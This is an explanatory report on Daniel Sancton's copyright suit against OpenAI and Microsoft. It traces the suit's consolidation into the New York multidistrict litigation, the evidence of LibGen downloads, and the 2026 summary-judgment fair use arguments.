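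The dates are a bigger problem for the argument about Books2. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, a year before *Madhouse* came out in May 2021, so the version of Books2 it used to train the original GPT-3 can't have contained the book. Sancton's claim must therefore rest on later models, though this is an inference from the dates that his lawyers don't address. They allege that OpenAI used Books2 again for GPT-3.5 and probably GPT-4, but that would help Sancton only if the company had added newer books in the meantime.

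OpenAI could have trained its later models on *Madhouse*. According to the Guild's complaint, OpenAI stopped training GPT-3.5 in September 2021, four months after the book was published. By then it was a bestseller, and pirates usually copy bestsellers quickly. The complaint also includes GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo, released that November.

OpenAI may well have copied *Madhouse*, but the lawyers had not shown that it did. They didn't have to at that stage, because a complaint needs only to make a plausible case, and the plaintiffs can then demand the defendant's records. Much of this complaint rests on "information and belief", the standard phrase for something that lawyers think is true but can't yet prove. The lawyers argued that they lacked proof because OpenAI was secretive, and evidence about downloads from LibGen did emerge later.

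### Eleven more authors and a new name

On 19 December eleven other nonfiction authors joined the suit: Jonathan Alter, Kai Bird, Taylor Branch, Rich Cohen, Eugene Linden, Daniel Okrent, Stacy Schiff, James Shapiro, Hampton Sides, Jia Tolentino and Simon Winchester. The Authors Guild, which supported them, counted twelve but named eleven. Bird, Branch and Schiff had each won a Pulitzer Prize, and Bird's biography of J. Robert Oppenheimer, written with Martin Sherwin, had just been made into a hit film. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft again did not immediately comment.

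The new plaintiffs strengthened the case because most of them had published books well before 2020, so the dates that rule out *Madhouse* from GPT-3's training data don't affect their claims. Press reports of their fame missed this. If OpenAI had shown that it never trained on Sancton's book, the original suit would have lost its only named plaintiff, but after December it would still have had eleven others. It is unknown whether the lawyers added them for that reason.

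They also redefined the class in December. In November they had asked to represent owners of nonfiction works with an ISBN, the number that identifies a published book, and owners of work in academic journals. The new definition drops the journals and covers nonfiction works that have an ISBN and a registration with the US Copyright Office, and that OpenAI and Microsoft used to train their models. It excludes works the book trade classifies as reference. The lawyers estimated that at least tens of thousands of authors and other copyright holders would qualify. Nobody outside the companies could tell exactly who qualified, because that depended on what the companies had copied.

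The registration requirement matters because it lets owners seek statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the owner's actual loss. In Todd, Nelson and his interviewer gave the usual range as $750 to $150,000 per work, with the maximum applying to wilful infringement, which Sancton's lawyers allege. For 20,000 books, the total would be between $15 million and $3 billion. The complaint asks for damages, without specifying an amount, and for a permanent order to stop the infringement.

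The court treated the suit as related to the Guild's, as Sancton's side had requested, according to Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data. *Sancton v. OpenAI* later became *Alter v. OpenAI*, because lawsuits usually take their short title from the first plaintiff listed. The lawyers had listed the twelve plaintiffs more or less alphabetically, with Alter first and Sancton seventh. The legal news service Law360 now files even its report of 21 November 2023, when Sancton was the only plaintiff, under *Alter et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*.

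## What became of the case and of Sancton's place in it

The suit Sancton started is still going, and judges have merged it with other authors' suits. He stopped being a named plaintiff at some point between December 2023 and September 2026.

### From twelve suits to one complaint

By May 2025 the court in Manhattan had consolidated Sancton's case into the Authors Guild's, according to the parties' *Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement* (2025). The suit by Basbanes and Gage was on hold until the court decided whether to certify a class in the combined case.

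By then OpenAI faced twelve suits over its training data, eight in New York and four in California, and it asked to have them all moved to California. The writers suing in *Alter* opposed sending the suits to one court, but preferred Manhattan if that happened. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges, can send similar suits to one court for everything before trial. Its *Transfer Order* (2025), issued on 3 April 2025, chose Manhattan, largely because Judge Sidney Stein already had six of the cases there. Some plaintiffs objected that their suits were too far along to merge. The panel disagreed because the lawyers had questioned only four witnesses under oath and expected to question at least forty more in the class actions alone.

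Stein kept the authors' class actions separate from the suits by *The New York Times* and other news organisations, but put them on the same schedule. On 22 May 2025 he told the authors to combine their complaints into one, without adding new products or kinds of claim. They filed it on 13 June. The combined complaint covers fiction and nonfiction, and Piracy Monitor's *Authors Guild et al* puts the proposed class at more than 100,000 authors and other copyright holders.

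The consolidated complaint kept the two claims from Sancton's suit, direct and contributory infringement, and added a third, vicarious infringement. Vicarious infringement applies to a party that could have supervised someone else's infringement and profited directly from it.

### The two rulings of 27 October 2025

OpenAI tried to narrow the new complaint in July, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025) reported. The company objected to two claims, one about ChatGPT's output and one about how OpenAI got the books. Stein let both go ahead in rulings on the same day in October.

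The first ruling concerned ChatGPT's outputs. The authors said that ChatGPT's summaries of their books and outlines for sequels were infringing copies. OpenAI replied that the complaint included no examples. Stein considered examples the authors had submitted later, including a detailed summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, and found that a reasonable jury could consider them substantially similar to the novel. He did not decide whether they were fair use, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the decision, *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

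This ruling would probably help a nonfiction book like *Madhouse* less than a novel. Stein relied on the plot, characters and setting, which a novelist invents. He had earlier rejected a similar claim about summaries of news articles because the summaries repeated mostly facts, as a summary of the *Belgica* expedition would.

The second ruling concerned downloading. OpenAI said the authors' claim was new, because their earlier suits had always tied the copying of books to training, and that adding it went against the judge's instructions. At a hearing on 8 October, OpenAI's lawyer Joe Gratz argued that the claim would bring in authors whose books the company had downloaded but never used (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Authors Spar Over Piracy Claim in AI Training Suit*, 2025).

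Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, disagreed. He wrote that a complaint has to set out facts but does not have to commit the plaintiffs to one legal theory. He quoted passages from three of the earlier complaints to show that the facts were already there. One was paragraph 87 of the amended complaint that Sancton and eleven other nonfiction authors had filed in December 2023. Their lawyers accused OpenAI of copying a "massive corpus of copyrighted books right from the internet" without paying for even one copy, and said the sources were almost certainly illegal. This was his clearest example, because none of the other passages he quoted mentions illegal sources.

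OpenAI won on one point when Stein removed newer models, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which left seven, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. Stein said Microsoft "slices the baloney too thin" in also seeking to remove the two GPT-4o models from the claims against it.

### Sancton leaves the list

When the Authors Guild (2026) announced its side's next motion in September 2026, it listed thirteen authors as named plaintiffs. Sancton was not among them, nor was Jonathan Alter, whose name had been in the case's title. OpenAI also counted thirteen in a brief filed the same day. Of the twelve nonfiction authors, only Taylor Branch, Stacy Schiff and James Shapiro remained.

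Seven of the seventeen novelists who had sued with the Guild in the original *Class Action Complaint* remained. Andrew Sean Greer and David Henry Hwang came from a California suit led by the novelist Michael Chabon. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* in that suit had named ten writers. Christopher Golden is the last of the thirteen.

It is unclear when Sancton left the case. The lawyers had to draw up a new list of plaintiffs for the consolidated complaint of June 2025, but press accounts of that complaint don't establish who was on it. Piracy Monitor names only "David Baldacci (et al)" and describes the group as the Guild's seventeen novelists, which was the 2023 line-up. MLex's *Authors file consolidated US complaint against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2025) mentions fiction and nonfiction authors without naming any. Bloomberg Law counted the novelist Paul Tremblay among the plaintiffs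 that July, but he, like Sancton, is not on the 2026 list.

There is no public record of why Sancton left, or of whether he or the lawyers decided it.

Justin Nelson, the lawyer who had filed Sancton's suit, stayed on and became interim lead counsel for all the authors. The suit's docket number still appears on the first page of their briefs.

Sancton could still benefit if the authors win. The Authors Guild's *Understanding the AI Class Action Lawsuits* explains that a class action covers everyone who fits the definition of the class, not just the named plaintiffs. But Stein would first have to certify a class, and in September 2026 the authors were still only proposing to represent one. The proposed class consists of authors whose books OpenAI or Microsoft "downloaded or otherwise reproduced", so Sancton would belong to it only if *Madhouse* was one of those books. If the authors lost before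 certification, the judgment would formally bind only the named plaintiffs. Sancton could then in principle sue again, though he would face a discouraging precedent.

### What OpenAI took from LibGen

On 4 September 2026, both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling a judge can make without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Their briefs contain the best public evidence so far of how OpenAI got its books, although the authors' lawyers had to black out many figures and quotations.

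OpenAI downloaded books at least twice from LibGen, the pirate library that Sancton's lawyers had suspected it of using. An employee downloaded the first batch in October and November 2018, according to the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026). After Microsoft invested $1 billion in June 2019, two more employees, Benjamin Mann and Chris Hallacy, downloaded another. OpenAI called the collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally, and Books1 and Books2 in its published paper on GPT-3.

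OpenAI (2026) confirms in its brief that it used books from LibGen to train GPT-3 in spring 2020 and GPT-3.5 in late 2021. It says it used none of them for the five later models in the case.

Sancton's lawyers were therefore right about where Books2 came from, but this does not help Sancton himself, because OpenAI downloaded both collections before *Madhouse* came out.

*Madhouse* could have reached OpenAI in other ways. The authors' lawyers accuse the company of downloading pirated books from a second source, whose name they blacked out. OpenAI also used material from public websites for its later models, including Common Crawl, a nonprofit's index of billions of web pages. The company accepts that some or all of the named plaintiffs' books, or parts of them, are on such sites. Neither brief gives evidence about *Madhouse* in particular.

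OpenAI deleted its LibGen files in the summer of 2022. The authors' lawyers say it did so because of legal concerns, and that these are the only training collections it has deleted. They want to show that OpenAI knew it was breaking the law, which could greatly increase the damages. In January 2026 OpenAI asked Stein to overturn an order to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that he said legal privilege might protect the messages, but that it was "not a good look" that the company had wavered in its explanation. The deletion is better evidence of what worried OpenAI in 2022 than of what its employees believed in 2018. The authors' lawyers say the employees knew at the time that LibGen was illegal, but they blacked out the supporting quotations.

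### The fair use arguments

For the purposes of its motion, OpenAI does not dispute that it trained some of its models on at least one of the authors' books. It argues that this was fair use, which it has the burden of proving. The authors' lawyers say their motion covers 194 books, while OpenAI counts 212, most of them fiction.

Two federal judges in California had already ruled on training AI models with books in 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, but that building a library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use but warned that other authors might win with better evidence of harm. Neither decision binds Stein, who must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

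The first of the four factors is the purpose of the copying. Judges favour "transformative" uses, which add something new with a different purpose. OpenAI argues that the authors wrote their books for people to read, whereas it used them to extract general patterns of language. It tests its models mainly on text that was not in their training data, and a model that had merely stored its training text would do badly on those tests.

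The authors' lawyers reply that OpenAI wanted its models to write books that would compete with their clients' books. They cite Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired in 2022 to improve its models' writing. He posted that his "research mission" was to have GPT write the last two books of Martin's series, and called displacing authors "acceptable economic disruption." The lawyers say the judges in the California cases saw no such evidence of intent to replace authors.

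The posts about Martin are embarrassing for OpenAI, but at least some date from 2025, after the newest model in the case came out in 2024. The lawyers also cite Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who they say acknowledged in May 2020 that the models could substitute for authors' work. That was just before GPT-3's release, so it is better timed as evidence, although foreseeing this effect doesn't mean OpenAI intended it.

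The authors also say OpenAI didn't need their books, because a model can recommend a park or write code without having been trained on *A Game of Thrones* or Schiff's biography of Cleopatra. OpenAI answers that it needed at least hundreds of billions of words, and it quotes Alsup's view that when so many works are necessary, using one is about as reasonable as using another.

The sides disagree most sharply about whether to judge the downloading separately from the training. The authors rely on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, which requires courts to judge each use of a work separately. They argue that downloading a book to avoid buying it is ordinary piracy, whatever the company does with the file later. OpenAI replies that it downloaded the books only to train models, so the two acts should be judged together. In 2015 the Second Circuit let Google scan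 millions of books for a search tool without asking whether the scanning was fair by itself, and Chhabria treated Meta's downloads the same way. But Google scanned books that libraries had lent it, so that decision doesn't settle how to treat copies from a pirate site.

The second factor, the nature of the copied work, should hurt nonfiction authors less than it might have. The authors' lawyers quote the Second Circuit's 2024 decision against the Internet Archive, which had lent out free digital copies of books. The judges placed both fiction and nonfiction "close to the core" of what copyright protects. OpenAI accepts that the books are creative but says it wanted only the parts nobody owns, such as facts and rules of language. It also says this factor seldom decides a case.

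The third factor is how much the defendant copied. OpenAI copied whole books, which normally counts against fair use. Based on the Google decision, it argues that the court should consider how much it showed to the public. An expert for OpenAI searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 passages taken word for word, or nearly so, from the plaintiffs' books. All but two were 32 words or shorter. The plaintiffs' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts to try to extract text, and the longest passage he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 0.6 percent of the novel. In the Google case, experts had pieced together 16 percent of a book.

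These numbers strongly support OpenAI's position on what readers can get from ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence about what the models have stored, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters its answers.

### Harm to the market for books

The Second Circuit has called the fourth factor, harm to the market, the most important. The authors claim three kinds of harm.

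The plaintiffs say OpenAI should have bought the books it took from LibGen, and that nobody would pay for books if everyone did the same. OpenAI says that one lost sale per title is too small to matter, and that it could have used libraries or second-hand copies instead.

The authors also say they are losing licence fees. They count more than 120 public licensing deals between AI companies and content owners, and more than $1 billion in payments for books. In 1994 the Second Circuit ruled against the oil company Texaco for photocopying journal articles, partly because it could have bought a licence from the Copyright Clearance Center, which now sells AI licences too. OpenAI calls the authors' argument circular, because a company needs a licence only if its use isn't fair. Both California judges agreed with OpenAI. The Second Circuit has held that owners can't claim lost fees for transformative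 uses, so the argument may depend on whether the court finds OpenAI's use transformative under the first factor.

The largest claim is "market dilution", the idea that AI-generated books will crowd out human-written books even without copying any sentences from them. Chhabria thought this could be a strong argument. Alsup rejected it, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. OpenAI agrees with Alsup and says copyright has never protected authors from competition by new, original work.

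OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, found no general fall in sales of the plaintiffs' books after OpenAI launched its products. He also compared more than 100 of them with books that OpenAI had not trained on and found no significant difference in sales. The plaintiffs offered no sales analysis of their own. They cite outside research that found AI-generated books were reaching the top of Amazon's Kindle rankings and depressing sales of other books, and they argue that the law lets a judge infer harm without sales data.

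Leonard's comparison is a poor test of dilution. If a flood of AI-generated books hurts authors, it should hurt them equally whether or not OpenAI used their books, so the two groups would look the same. His finding that sales held up is more relevant, but it concerns writers such as John Grisham, whom readers look for by name. Chhabria himself doubted that AI-generated books would take many sales from well-known authors. Lesser-known writers may be more vulnerable, but they are not the named plaintiffs.

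### Microsoft and the contributory claim

The contributory claim against Microsoft, which Sancton made in 2023, is still pending but on hold. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on contributory infringement in a dispute between the internet provider Cox and Sony's record labels over piracy by Cox's customers. The authors' claim instead concerns Microsoft's help to OpenAI. In a footnote to their September brief, the authors' lawyers say they are maintaining the claim but not seeking summary judgment on it, because it depends on disputed facts.

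They instead ask Stein to hold Microsoft vicariously liable. They must show that Microsoft could have supervised OpenAI's copying and had a direct financial interest in it, but they don't have to show what Microsoft knew. Knowledge was the weak point of the contributory claim in Sancton's complaint, so the change is sensible, though most of their evidence about Microsoft's control is blacked out.

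The lawyers also accuse the companies of passing copies of the books to each other. OpenAI replies that the authors never included this in their complaint. The authors did not ask for summary judgment on ChatGPT's outputs, the subject of Stein's first October ruling. OpenAI says Stein can find that the training was fair without ruling on the outputs.

### Outside briefs and the wait for a ruling

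On 6 November 2026 Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from interested outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Association of American Publishers and PEN America on the authors' side, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association on OpenAI's. Writers' groups were divided, with the Authors Alliance backing OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), supporting the authors, argued that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. The law professor Matthew Sag formally supported neither party, but he called the training highly transformative and the harm from dilution speculative in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI quoted twenty briefs in its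 favour, including one from the US government.

The final written replies were also due on 6 November, three weeks later than first planned, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). As of 11 November, Stein had not ruled. If he finds that important facts are in dispute, the case will go to trial.
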